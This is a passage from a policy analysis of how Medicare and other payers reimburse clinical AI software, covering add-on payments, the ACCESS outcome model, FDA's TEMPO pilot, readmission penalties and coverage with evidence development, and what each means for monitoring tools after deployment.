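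Medicare still has not settled how to price subscriptions. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, it approved an add-on for BriefCase-Triage, an Aidoc product that flags urgent findings in CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026) gives the maximum as $137.53 a case, or 65% of the average cost, which implies an average cost of about $212. Medicare also asked for comments on whether to recalculate the cost per case each year using the latest subscriber numbers. If it did, the add-on would shrink as more patients shared each subscription.

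### Two hospitals, one fee

The insurer pays the hospital, and the hospital pays the developer. Auble (2026), in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*, lists subscriptions, licences and "per-click" fees among the ways hospitals acquire such software. Suppose two hospitals use the plaque software, but only one logs its output, has cardiologists check a sample of scans and reports errors to the developer. Medicare pays both $950.50 per use, so the hospital that monitors the software has to cover the extra cost itself.

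The fee also makes it expensive to switch a tool off. A hospital that analyses 500 scans a year would bill about $475,000 at Medicare's rate. If it paused the tool for four weeks to investigate a suspected fault, the hospital and a developer paid per use would lose about $36,600 between them. Michigan's decision to silence its sepsis alerts in 2020 would have been harder if each alert, or each patient scored, had brought in money.

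If hospitals drop a product after it fails, the developer loses the fee from every later use, so a higher fee gives it more to lose. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to raising the developer's share of the harm. But it works only for faults that hospitals notice, and nobody is paid to notice them.

The insurer can't easily detect the fault either. A claim records that the hospital used the software on a patient on a certain day, but not what the software's answer was or whether it was right. An insurer could compare claims with later diagnoses, but it would miss errors that never led to a diagnosis, just as the automated sepsis rule missed patients whom nobody had treated.

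### What monitoring costs a hospital

Price's observation that insurers rarely reimburse monitoring goes back to *A market failure is preventing efficient diffusion of health care AI software* (2022), which he wrote with Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu of Duke University. They argued that hospitals need their own infrastructure to test and monitor AI. A hospital recovers the cost of this infrastructure only if the AI tool saves money in some other way.

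Published estimates of that cost are scarce, and the best documented one is small. *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of two models at Stanford that identify patients who may be near the end of life. The auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if particular patients died within a set time, and compared the answers with the models' predictions. They also compared the models' performance across sex, race and age groups. The audit took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months.

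That is about 58 hours a model, or less than $6,000 at $100 an hour. A hospital that ran 40 models and audited each one twice a year would need about 4,600 hours a year, the work of more than two full-time staff, at a cost of about $460,000. Repeat audits should go faster than the first. But asking clinicians for their opinion is cheaper than reading charts to find out what happened to the patient, and the Stanford figure leaves out the cost of investigating and fixing the problems an audit finds.

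Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have tested their AI and predictive models, according to a national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-five percent of hospitals reported using such models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. The survey could not separate the effect of money from that of skilled staff, which rich hospitals also tend to have, and it counted a single test the same as continuous monitoring.

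### The easier route to the add-on closes

From 2020, an alternative pathway let devices with FDA "breakthrough" status get Medicare's add-on payment without evidence that they substantially improved care. FDA gives this status to devices that may treat or diagnose serious conditions better than existing ones, and their makers get faster review and more contact with the agency. Medicare accepted the status as proof that a device was new. The maker only had to show that the usual payment was too low.

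Applications rose from 18 for fiscal year 2020, the last before the change, to 47 for 2027. Of those 47, 32 came by the easier route and 15 by the standard one. Medicare approved 19, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), 16 of them by the easier route, and continued payment for 41 older products. It expects its add-on and similar payments for new inpatient technology to grow by about $779m in 2027, according to CMS's *Final Payment Rules* (2026). (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the agency that runs Medicare.)

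In April 2026 CMS proposed abolishing the easier route, citing the "limited evaluation process" for these applications. It said that Medicare patients would be better served if every product with an add-on had shown that it improved their care. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that CMS adopted the repeal on 31 July, over the objections of cardiologists and others. Applications for fiscal year 2028 onwards must meet all three standard conditions. Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments* (2026) adds that the repeal also covers a similar extra payment for devices in outpatient care, for applications received from 1 October 2026.

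The repeal gives developers a stronger reason to test before they apply. It does little to encourage work after release, because Medicare judges the improvement once, on evidence from before the award, and then pays the add-on until it recalculates its usual payments. Aidoc's product qualified by the easier route. Under the new rule, Aidoc would have to show that flagging scans faster helped patients, but it still would not have to show that the flags were as accurate in the second year as in the first.

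Ropes & Gray warns that if fewer devices get the add-on payment, hospitals may adopt them more slowly, which would delay evidence from ordinary use. That delay matters for AI because many problems appear only at new sites. But ordinary use produces evidence only if someone collects it, and the add-on never paid anyone to do so. Slower adoption also means that fewer patients are exposed to a product before its faults are found.

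### A payment class for software

On 2 July 2026 CMS proposed a separate Medicare payment class called Software as a Medical Service. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (2026) describes it as software that uses algorithms to analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. CMS explained that its outpatient system sets rates from the materials and resources a service uses. Running software one more time uses very little of either, and most of the software's value lies in a proprietary algorithm.

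The proposal covered 36 codes. CMS would move 21 of them into new technology classes that paid roughly the 2026 rates, and would label the whole group to track its claims. CMS would also stop paying for ten software analyses of laboratory results as if they were laboratory tests. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, called the arrangement "a structured holding pen" because it would keep prices steady while CMS looked for a lasting method.

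CMS also asked whether it should pay less when several software codes appear on the same claim. Auble notes that the agency saw risks to the programme's integrity in how hospitals buy these products. Once a patient has had a scan, a hospital can run a second and third algorithm on it at almost no cost and bill for each.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a November 2026 payment rule, but officials were still working out what some AI-enabled services are worth and asking industry for advice. There is still no single payment route for medical AI.

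The eventual payment method could include the cost of keeping software safe, but a higher rate for every use would also go to developers that skipped this work. CMS could instead pay the full rate only for software whose maker had reported its performance in the past year. The main changes in the July proposal did not include such a condition.

### Rewarding volume

*Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022), written soon after Medicare began to pay for AI, raises the concern that paying for each use will lead to overuse. A fee for each use gives hospitals a reason to run a tool on patients who will gain little from it, and gives developers a reason to sell tools that hospitals can run often. The problem is worse for software than for services such as surgery, where the surgeon's time limits the number of procedures.

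In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and within a few years Medicare was paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared nearly 500,000 mammograms read with the software and about 130,000 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

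The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. There is less doubt about how the software was paid for. Insurers paid for its use on millions of scans for more than a decade, and neither the fee nor its amount depended on anyone finding out whether the software worked in practice. Medicare did not fold the extra fee into the price of the mammogram until 2017, two years after the study appeared.

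Parikh and Helmchen suggest five alternatives. An insurer could:

- pay nothing separate for AI, so that hospitals buy only tools that save them money or improve care enough to be worth their price;
- pay for better outcomes instead of for volume;
- make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a set amount of a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated standard;
- pay for a new tool for a limited time;
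- pay more for tools that work across different hospitals' record systems and for developers that reduce bias.

If a hospital receives no separate fee for using an AI tool, it loses no income by switching off a faulty one, and it keeps any savings from doing so. But it also has to fund monitoring itself, and hundreds of hospitals ran the Epic sepsis model, a weak predictor, under roughly these conditions. An advance market commitment could require years of maintenance, but the buyer would need a way to check that it was done. Of these options, a bonus for reducing bias comes closest to paying for monitoring, because a developer can earn it honestly only by measuring how its product performs in different groups of patients.

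Medicare's add-on payment is already time-limited, but it ends because Medicare's data have come to reflect the product's cost. A time limit does more for safety if the insurer reviews new evidence before renewing payment. The developer may then lose income on a known date if its product has drifted, so it has a reason to find the drift before then. Making payment conditional on collecting data goes further.

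### Why developers want the fee

Developers need revenue to maintain their tools. Bettelheim reports that hospitals told Medicare its narrow payment rules don't account for all the AI equipment now available. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that health systems put administrative AI first because its financial return is more reliable. If clinical tools bring in no money, those that hospitals do install may get the least upkeep.

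Pear Therapeutics is the usual example of a company that ran short of revenue. It sold apps that doctors prescribed like drugs. The FDA authorised the first, for addiction, in 2017, and Pear's products drew on several clinical trials. Pear reported that doctors wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions in 2022, but its revenue that year was about $12.7m because patients left many prescriptions unfilled and insurers refused to pay for many others. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and laid off about 170 people, more than 90% of its staff. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for denying payment. Buyers paid about $6m in total for its products and patents.

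As a result, patients already using an app had nobody to answer their fault reports until a buyer chose to take over the product. Even a poorly designed per-use fee does not leave a product in a worse position than that.

Pear's collapse is weaker evidence for per-use fees than it first appears. Pear already charged a price per prescription. It failed because insurers would not cover its apps, and any steady payment, such as an annual contract with each insurer, would also have kept it going. Some insurers also doubted that the apps helped patients enough to justify their price, and a payment system that kept every such firm in business would pay for a lot of software that doesn't work. In addition, Pear's apps delivered a fixed course of therapy, so they needed much less upkeep than a predictor whose accuracy drifts.

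Revenue from a per-use fee grows with the number of users, so it can keep up with the part of the monitoring cost that grows too. But the developer is free to spend that money on sales staff instead.

### How three payment models fit AI

In May 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, brought together hospital leaders, insurers, developers, investors and officials to discuss how to pay for AI that takes over clinical work. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), published in July, sets out their conclusions, using high blood pressure as an example. Today a patient brings readings to an appointment and the doctor adjusts the medicine. With assistive AI, software monitors the readings between visits and drafts a change for the doctor to approve. With autonomous AI, software adjusts the dose itself and a doctor mostly supervises.

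Fee-for-service, the usual US arrangement, pays for each visit or procedure. PHTI argues that it suits AI less well as the software does more of the work. Fee-for-service assumes that more care takes more of a clinician's time, which limits how much an insurer can be billed, but software removes that limit. Even assistive software can raise spending, because a doctor who needs ten minutes per visit instead of twenty can see twice as many patients at the same fee. PHTI thinks new billing codes for autonomous AI would probably make this worse unless they were priced low and tied to results.

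Capitation pays a fixed sum per patient for a period, whatever care the patient needs. Pay-for-performance pays for services but adjusts the amount for quality or cost. PHTI considers both better suited to AI than fee-for-service, but thinks neither gives providers enough reason to adopt AI. Changing how a clinic works is expensive, most providers deal with many insurers that pay in different ways, and it is hard to prove which tool produced a saving.

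PHTI supports this with a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts reward them for controlling the total cost of care. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, a widespread chronic condition. This was Pear's own market, so the result may partly reflect doubts about those particular products.

PHTI writes mainly about adoption and cost. Asking who pays when a fault leads to more care would extend the same comparison to safety work.

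| Payment model | PHTI's main concern | Who pays when an unnoticed fault leads to more care | Reason for the provider to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Too much use and higher spending | Mostly the insurer; the provider may earn more | Weak |
| Pay-for-performance | Too little reason to adopt | Partly the provider, if the harm affects a measured target | Moderate, for measured harms only |
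| Capitation | Too little reason to adopt; savings hard to trace to one tool | The provider | Strongest, if it can trace the harm to the tool |

Suppose a blood-pressure tool drifts and sends ten more patients a year to hospital, at $15,000 each. Under fee-for-service, the insurer pays the $150,000. A medical group that is paid by capitation and responsible for hospital costs would pay it instead, so the group would gain from any monitoring that prevented the admissions for less. But if only a fifth of the group's patients are under capitation, it loses about $30,000, and monitoring that costs $50,000 is no longer worthwhile for it. According to PHTI, a mixture of insurers slows adoption, and that mixture weakens the reason to monitor in the same way.

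The medical group also has to link ten extra admissions to the tool, when patients with high blood pressure end up in hospital for many other reasons. If it can't, it will treat them as bad luck. Capitation also acts on the group, which can drop the tool but not repair it, so it puts pressure on the developer only through the group's threat to leave.

PHTI recommends tying payment for AI to results, as Medicare's ACCESS model does for chronic disease, and paying clinicians fairly for overseeing AI and checking its output. The payments to clinicians would fund part of post-deployment safety work, but not the developer's repairs. PHTI also wants rates to start high enough to encourage early adoption, then fall as use grows and the cost of each use declines towards the price of computing.

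The falling rate could discourage maintenance. PHTI's cost estimate fits a product that needs no further work once it is running, but the sepsis predictor needed a new threshold and new labels at every site. Suppose a developer earns $100 for each of 10,000 uses a year and spends $0.4m on monitoring. If the insurer cuts the rate to $40 because computing has become cheaper, the developer's income falls from $1m to $0.4m, and monitoring would use all of it. Monitoring is also the easiest expense to cut, because no insurer will notice that it has stopped.

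## Paying for results

An insurer that pays for results doesn't need to know whether a hospital monitors its software, because the payment falls if a neglected tool gets worse and patients do worse. Medicare began testing outcome payment nationwide on 5 July 2026 in the ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which PHTI pointed to as a way of paying for AI.

### How ACCESS pays

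Under ACCESS, which runs until June 2036, Medicare pays organisations to look after people with chronic conditions. The organisations can use any mix of clinicians, apps, connected blood-pressure cuffs and AI. Patients enrol in one of four tracks. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* lists the conditions below, and its *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the yearly payments per patient, which apply until the end of 2027.

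| Track | Qualifying conditions | First year | Later years | Results that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of abnormal blood fats, excess weight and prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Blood pressure, weight, cholesterol, blood sugar |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate kidney disease, or disease of the arteries | $420 | $210 | The same |
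| Musculoskeletal | Pain lasting more than three months | $180 | None | Questionnaires on pain and function |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | Questionnaires on symptoms |

Medicare pays 80% of each amount, and the patient owes the other 20%, which the organisation may choose not to collect. The organisation sends a claim every month and receives a twelfth of Medicare's share until it has received half. CMS withholds the other half until the patient's 12 months are over. The organisation can't bill Medicare separately for treating the patient, but other firms still bill for drugs, laboratory tests and scans.

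A patient counts as a success only if they meet every target that applies to them. Most targets can be met in two ways. For blood pressure, the systolic reading (the upper number) must end the year either below 130 or at least 15 points lower than it began. CMS's earlier example was a fall of 10 points. If at least half of an organisation's patients succeed, CMS releases everything it withheld. If fewer do, the organisation receives a proportional part of the full payment, so a 40% success rate earns 80% of it. The cut never exceeds half of the full payment, which is the reduction at a 25% success rate.

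CMS can make a separate cut of up to 25% if more than a tenth of patients receive certain duplicate services from other Medicare providers, but it applies only the larger of the two cuts. It can also remove an organisation for poor results, breaking the rules or persistent overtreatment.

### What monitoring is worth to the organisation

For an organisation with 1,000 first-year patients in the $420 track, the full fee is $420,000. CMS withholds half of Medicare's $336,000 share, so $168,000 depends on results. The organisation receives none of the withheld money if it has 250 successes and all of it if it has 500. Each extra success between those points adds $672 to its payment, while extra successes below 250 or above 500 add nothing.

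Suppose the organisation relies on an AI tool that has a 20% chance of developing a fault during the year. An unnoticed fault would stop 100 patients from reaching their targets. With monitoring and a prompt fix, 80 of those patients would still reach them.

| Successes with no fault | With an unnoticed fault | With the fault found and fixed | Payment saved by the fix | Expected yearly gain from monitoring |
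|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 550 | 630 | $0 | $0 |
| 550 | 450 | 530 | $33,600 | $6,720 |
| 450 | 350 | 430 | $53,760 | $10,752 |
| 300 | 200 | 280 | $20,160 | $4,032 |
| 200 | 100 | 180 | $0 | $0 |

An audit like Stanford's costs a little under $6,000 a model. If the fix cost little, the audit would barely pay for itself in the second row and easily do so in the third. In the first row it would earn the organisation nothing, although the same 80 patients would benefit.

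In practice the cutoffs are less sharp than in the table, because no organisation knows its success rate in advance. One that expects 550 successes may end up with 480, so it has some reason to guard against a shortfall. Many organisations may fall in the range where results affect payment. If each patient had four targets and an 80% chance of meeting each one independently, only 41% of patients would succeed by meeting all four.

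The same limits apply to updates. An update that raised successes from 520 to 600 would earn nothing extra at the current 50% threshold. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a threshold that rises with each year an organisation takes part, but the payment document keeps it at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027. The same update would be worth $44,800 at a 60% threshold.

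Other parts of the design weaken the incentive over time. After the first year the fee halves, so each success is worth at most $336, even though drift has had longer to develop. Organisations may also submit a patient's final results early, by up to 90 days in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks and up to 180 days in the other two. The success still counts if the patient then gets worse, so a fault that appears in a depression app in the second half of the year may cost the organisation nothing. The organisation must still report measurements every quarter, but CMS uses them for audits and evaluation, not to set payment.

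Publishing results could reward organisations for improving beyond the threshold. CMS plans to list each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, in a directory where patients and doctors could see the difference between 55% and 65%. Andor Health's *Psynergy Health Listed in the CMS ACCESS Participant Directory on Medicare.gov* (2026) reports that the directory was live by September 2026, but year-end results can't appear in it before 2027.

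### Who receives the reward

CMS pays the care organisation, which must enrol in Medicare as a provider and appoint a physician to oversee care. If a developer only supplies software, its pay depends on its contract with the organisation. A developer that charges a flat $60 per patient earns $60,000 for 1,000 patients, whether 600 of them succeed or 300. As under capitation, the payment rules then give the developer an incentive to improve results only because the organisation could stop buying its software.

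A contract could pass part of the risk to the developer. If the developer bore half of any cut, then in the third row of the table it and the organisation would each gain about $5,400 a year from monitoring. Monitoring that cost $8,000 would then be worthwhile for the two together but not for either alone, so they would also have to agree to share its cost.

The developer can avoid this problem by becoming the care organisation. Psynergy Health, which Andor Health calls its "AI-native clinical services arm", appears in the ACCESS directory. A company that runs both the clinic and the software can repair the faults that lose it money. But it has no independent customer who might notice a fault and complain.

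### Devices in use before FDA review

ACCESS organisations may use software that counts as a medical device only if it complies with FDA's rules or FDA has agreed not to enforce them. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) sets the terms of a companion programme under which a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce its requirements for authorisation before sale, or the rules on informed consent and ethics review that normally govern research. In return, the agency expects the manufacturer to collect data on how the device performs in ordinary care, share them, and use them to apply for authorisation.

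FDA plans to accept up to about ten US manufacturers in each of the four ACCESS areas and to reject devices that could pose a serious risk to patients. The exemption doesn't extend to patients outside ACCESS, according to the agency's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July. Dexcom's programme gives patients and clinicians glucose data with AI-generated insights and tailored guidance. Three more companies had joined by 21 August (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). SonderMind offers an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety. Limbic's Unpacked is an AI voice agent that delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, with clinician oversight (Fierce Healthcare, *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*).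 Cadence uses an algorithm to adjust blood-pressure medication.

The case for TEMPO rests partly on the lack of evidence about patient outcomes from the usual route. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) covers a study that found only three of more than 1,300 FDA-cleared AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes. TEMPO applicants, by contrast, may have to submit a plan for monitoring performance, a statistical plan for measuring outcomes, and a schedule for reporting adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. Those reports could capture harms that don't affect ACCESS payments, and the manufacturer, which can change the device, is responsible for producing them.

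The worry is that patients use a device before FDA has finished reviewing it. FDA asks for evidence of adequate safety before it selects a manufacturer, but the manufacturer proposes its own performance goals and plan for reducing risk. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a post on a health-AI news site, reports that critics complain the companies largely set their own safety limits.

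Those limits matter most for the mental health products. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. A patient who had none of these at enrolment can develop them later, so the limit protects patients only if someone keeps checking for them.

ACCESS organisations must tell patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. Consent helps patients decide whether to take part, but it doesn't help anyone find faults. The manufacturer needs good data to win authorisation, so it has more reason to measure benefits carefully than to look for failures. FDA's notice doesn't provide for publishing the data. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics, says that SonderMind, Cadence and Dexcom have published little about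 the design of the studies behind their products, though Limbic has published more.

More than 150 organisations had applied to join ACCESS by April 2026 (Medical Economics, 2026). The first patients finish their 12 months in July 2027, so there are no year-end results yet for ACCESS or for the devices in TEMPO. CMS is randomly assigning about a tenth of eligible patients to a control group in the first year, which should show whether the model as a whole improves health or saves money. Because the trial compares ACCESS with ordinary Medicare, it won't show how organisations that monitor their software differ from those that don't.

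### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

An older Medicare scheme offers more than a decade of evidence on paying for results. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, has since October 2012 cut Medicare payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often within 30 days of discharge. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added chronic lung disease, hip and knee replacement, and coronary bypass surgery.

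For each condition, CMS estimates how many of a hospital's patients would have been readmitted if an average hospital had treated them, given their ages and illnesses, and compares that with the number who were. A hospital with too many readmissions loses a percentage of its basic Medicare payments for all patients, not just those with the listed conditions. The maximum was 1% in the first year and has been 3% since the third, so a hospital with $100m of such payments can lose up to $3m a year. A hospital that does better than expected gets no bonus, much as in ACCESS. But the readmissions target depends on other hospitals' performance, so it becomes harder to meet as they improve.

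Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that the readmission rate for the program's first three conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while the rate for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. The decline was fastest soon after Congress passed the law creating the program, before any hospital had paid a penalty. The team also checked whether hospitals were avoiding readmissions by keeping returning patients under "observation", a status that doesn't count as an admission. Observation stays became more common, but the hospitals where they increased most were not the ones where readmissions fell most.

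Changes in record-keeping may also explain part of the decline. CMS adjusts its estimate for each patient's recorded illnesses, so a hospital that lists more diagnoses appears to treat sicker patients, and its adjusted readmission rate falls even if just as many patients return. Around the time the programme began, a new electronic claims format let hospitals list more diagnoses. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* that allowing for this change shrank the decline for the penalised conditions by 48%. After a further correction for different starting rates, the decline was no larger than in the comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

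The dispute over deaths is harder to settle. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2018) covers about 8 million hospital stays. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme, by 0.49 points after its announcement and by a further 0.52 points once penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster, but deaths after heart attack did not. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if some hospitals had turned away people who needed a bed.

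Other findings weaken the case that the penalties caused the increase in deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase linked to the start of the penalties when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission, rather than from the day of discharge. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the programme, and that the trend did not change when it began. Several members of that team worked under contract to CMS on its performance measures, which gave them both expertise and a stake in the answer.

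No study has shown conclusively that the readmission penalties killed patients. The argument has lasted partly because the target doesn't measure deaths. A patient who dies at home on the tenth day after discharge has not been readmitted, so the case counts in the hospital's favor when the penalty is calculated.

### What outcome targets miss

It was hard to separate the effect of the penalties from other changes in the readmission studies, and it is just as hard for an ACCESS organisation to isolate the effect of its software. CMS compares each patient's measurements with their own from a year earlier. Someone who enrols during a bad week with a systolic pressure of 160 may have a reading of 145 a year later without any help. If the patient's own doctor prescribes a new weight-loss drug, the organisation gets credit for the weight loss. CMS has addressed one version of the problem, which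 involves patients whose blood pressure is high only in a clinic. An organisation that reports normal home readings for such a patient may keep up to two months' payment, while one that hides them must repay everything.

Chance also makes faults hard to detect from payments. In an organisation with 1,000 patients and a 45% success rate, luck alone would typically move the number who meet their targets by about 16 either way, or roughly $10,600 in payment. A fault that made ten patients miss their targets would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Even a large drop in payment arrives only after the year has ended and doesn't identify the cause. To find a fault in time, an organisation still has to log and check the tool's outputs.

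Patient selection can make the software look better than it is. CMS measures improvement from each patient's starting point, so organisations have less reason to avoid people who are far from a healthy reading. But patients whom an organisation loses touch with still count as failures, which discourages it from dropping difficult patients and also from recruiting people who move often or lack a reliable phone. Organisations can also ask CMS to approve extra medical exclusions. If the people for whom a tool works worst never enrol, the problem will not show up in the payments or in the developer's data.

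The targets are also narrow. The blood-pressure and diabetes blood-sugar targets have no lower limit, so a patient with a final systolic pressure of 85 has met the blood-pressure target even if the patient keeps fainting. An organisation whose algorithm adjusts medication can therefore earn full payment by overtreating patients. CMS watches claims for signs of excessive treatment and can remove organisations that persist, but it relies on spotting a pattern, and a fall that never leads to a medical bill does not appear in the claims.

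Rare harms have almost no effect on payment. Suppose a dosing error seriously injures one patient in every 1,000. If that patient misses a target, the organisation in the example loses at most $672, and nothing if more than half of its other patients succeed. An organisation with 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of seeing no such injury in a year, so it may never learn of the error from its own patients. The calculation also excludes patients who become ineligible during the year, for example by entering a hospice. Presumably it excludes patients who die too, in which case a fatal error would not count as a failure.

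ACCESS organisations must have a written safety plan for identifying and handling adverse events, and a physician must make sure staff follow it. But the amount they are paid doesn't depend on what adverse events they find or whether anyone tells the developer.

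## Coverage that depends on collecting evidence

ACCESS pays for changes in patients' health whether or not the software caused them. Under coverage with evidence development (CED), Medicare pays for a product only when patients receive it as part of an approved study meant to measure the product's effects. Medicare has used this arrangement since 2005, mostly for devices and procedures.

### How Medicare attaches the condition

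By law, Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and FDA authorisation doesn't establish that a product meets this standard. Trials run for FDA often include few older people or people with several illnesses, and they may measure a laboratory value or an image instead of survival or quality of life. CMS's current guidance, *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), gives such gaps as the reason to use CED. If a product looks promising but has too little evidence for ordinary coverage, CMS can use a statutory exception that allows payment for care given as part of research.

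CMS attaches the condition in a national coverage determination, a ruling that applies to Medicare nationwide. It issues about eight a year, while regional contractors make most coverage decisions. Once CMS formally accepts a request, it generally has six months to publish a proposal, or nine if it consults its advisory committee or commissions an outside assessment, according to CMS's *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline*. The public then has 30 days to comment, and CMS has 60 more days to decide.

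The ruling usually lists the questions CMS wants answered. A sponsor then has to propose a study, which CMS approves after review by a federal research agency. The study can be a randomised trial, an analysis of billing claims, or a registry (a database to which hospitals report every patient who has the treatment). Under the 2024 guidance, sponsors should commit to a timetable, measure outcomes that matter to patients and report results within 12 months of the study's main completion date. Medicare covers the product only for patients in the study.

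Medicare pays for the treatment, but the ruling may not settle who pays for the data. In *Coverage With Evidence Development*, a review of the whole programme, Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022) identify this uncertainty as one reason some studies never start.

The condition ends when CMS reopens the ruling to remove it, which anyone can ask CMS to do. CMS states in its guidance that the condition should not last indefinitely, but it sets no maximum length.

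### Fourteen years of heart valves

Transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) treats aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which the heart pumps blood to the body. A doctor passes a folded artificial valve through a blood vessel and opens it inside the old one, which avoids open-heart surgery. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, from CMS, records that the agency agreed to cover the procedure under CED on 1 May 2012. Hospitals had to report to a national, audited registry, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*, and both they and their heart teams had to perform a minimum number of procedures. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons and the American College of Cardiology run the registry together.

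Hospitals and valve makers pay for the evidence collection. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), a non-profit that wants the condition removed, says each hospital pays $25,000 to join and $10,000 a year. A column in Townhall (2026), which also opposes the condition, gives an annual fee of $10,500, or roughly $9m across about 860 hospitals. At $10,500, a hospital that performs 100 procedures a year pays $105 per patient. Medicare paid hospitals $45,000 for each case in 2018, of which more than $30,000 went on the valve, according to KFF Health News' *Hospitals Battle For Control Over Fast-Growing Heart-Valve Procedure*. The annual fee is small by comparison, but it excludes the wages of the staff who enter the data.

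Edwards Lifesciences, the market leader, asked CMS in July 2025 to reconsider the evidence requirement for TAVR, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Invites Comments on Proposed Decision Memo for TAVR* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that Edwards called the requirement outdated and a barrier to care. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026) wanted it to continue until doctors knew the long-term outcomes and how long the valves last.

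CMS decided on 10 September 2026 to end CED for patients with symptoms and to cover patients without symptoms for the first time, but only under CED, as Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports. CED had applied to patients with symptoms for 14 years and four months.

The proposal that preceded this decision did not explicitly require hospitals to take part in a registry, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). The heart societies objected, and in a July letter the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography & Interventions (SCAI, 2026) asked CMS to keep reporting mandatory even where it dropped CED. The societies argued for registries again after the final decision, in the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination*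 (2026).

Walter's *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem*, an analysis published in October 2026, supports them. It reports registry data showing that the stroke rate after TAVR is no longer falling, and that strokes in hospital are more common with self-expanding valves than with other types. Doctors may choose those valves for patients already at higher risk, so the link doesn't prove that the design causes strokes. But a single hospital could hardly have noticed the link, because if strokes followed 2% of procedures, a hospital with 100 patients a year would see only two.

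### What the condition has produced since 2005

CMS attached CED to 27 coverage decisions between 2005 and 2022, by Zeitler and colleagues' count. In four cases, it removed the condition after four to 12 years and kept national coverage: stents for the neck arteries, implanted defibrillators for preventing sudden death, MRI scans for people with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for wounds that will not heal. CMS counts only three such cases in its 2024 guidance. In the heart valve decision, CMS removed the condition only in part.

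In two more cases, CMS revoked the national ruling and left coverage to its regional contractors. The ruling on artificial hearts lasted 13 years and produced six trials before CMS revoked it, at the manufacturer's request, as "no longer necessary or appropriate". The other ruling covered home oxygen for cluster headaches, but nobody proposed a study in ten years, partly because no company stood to earn much from one.

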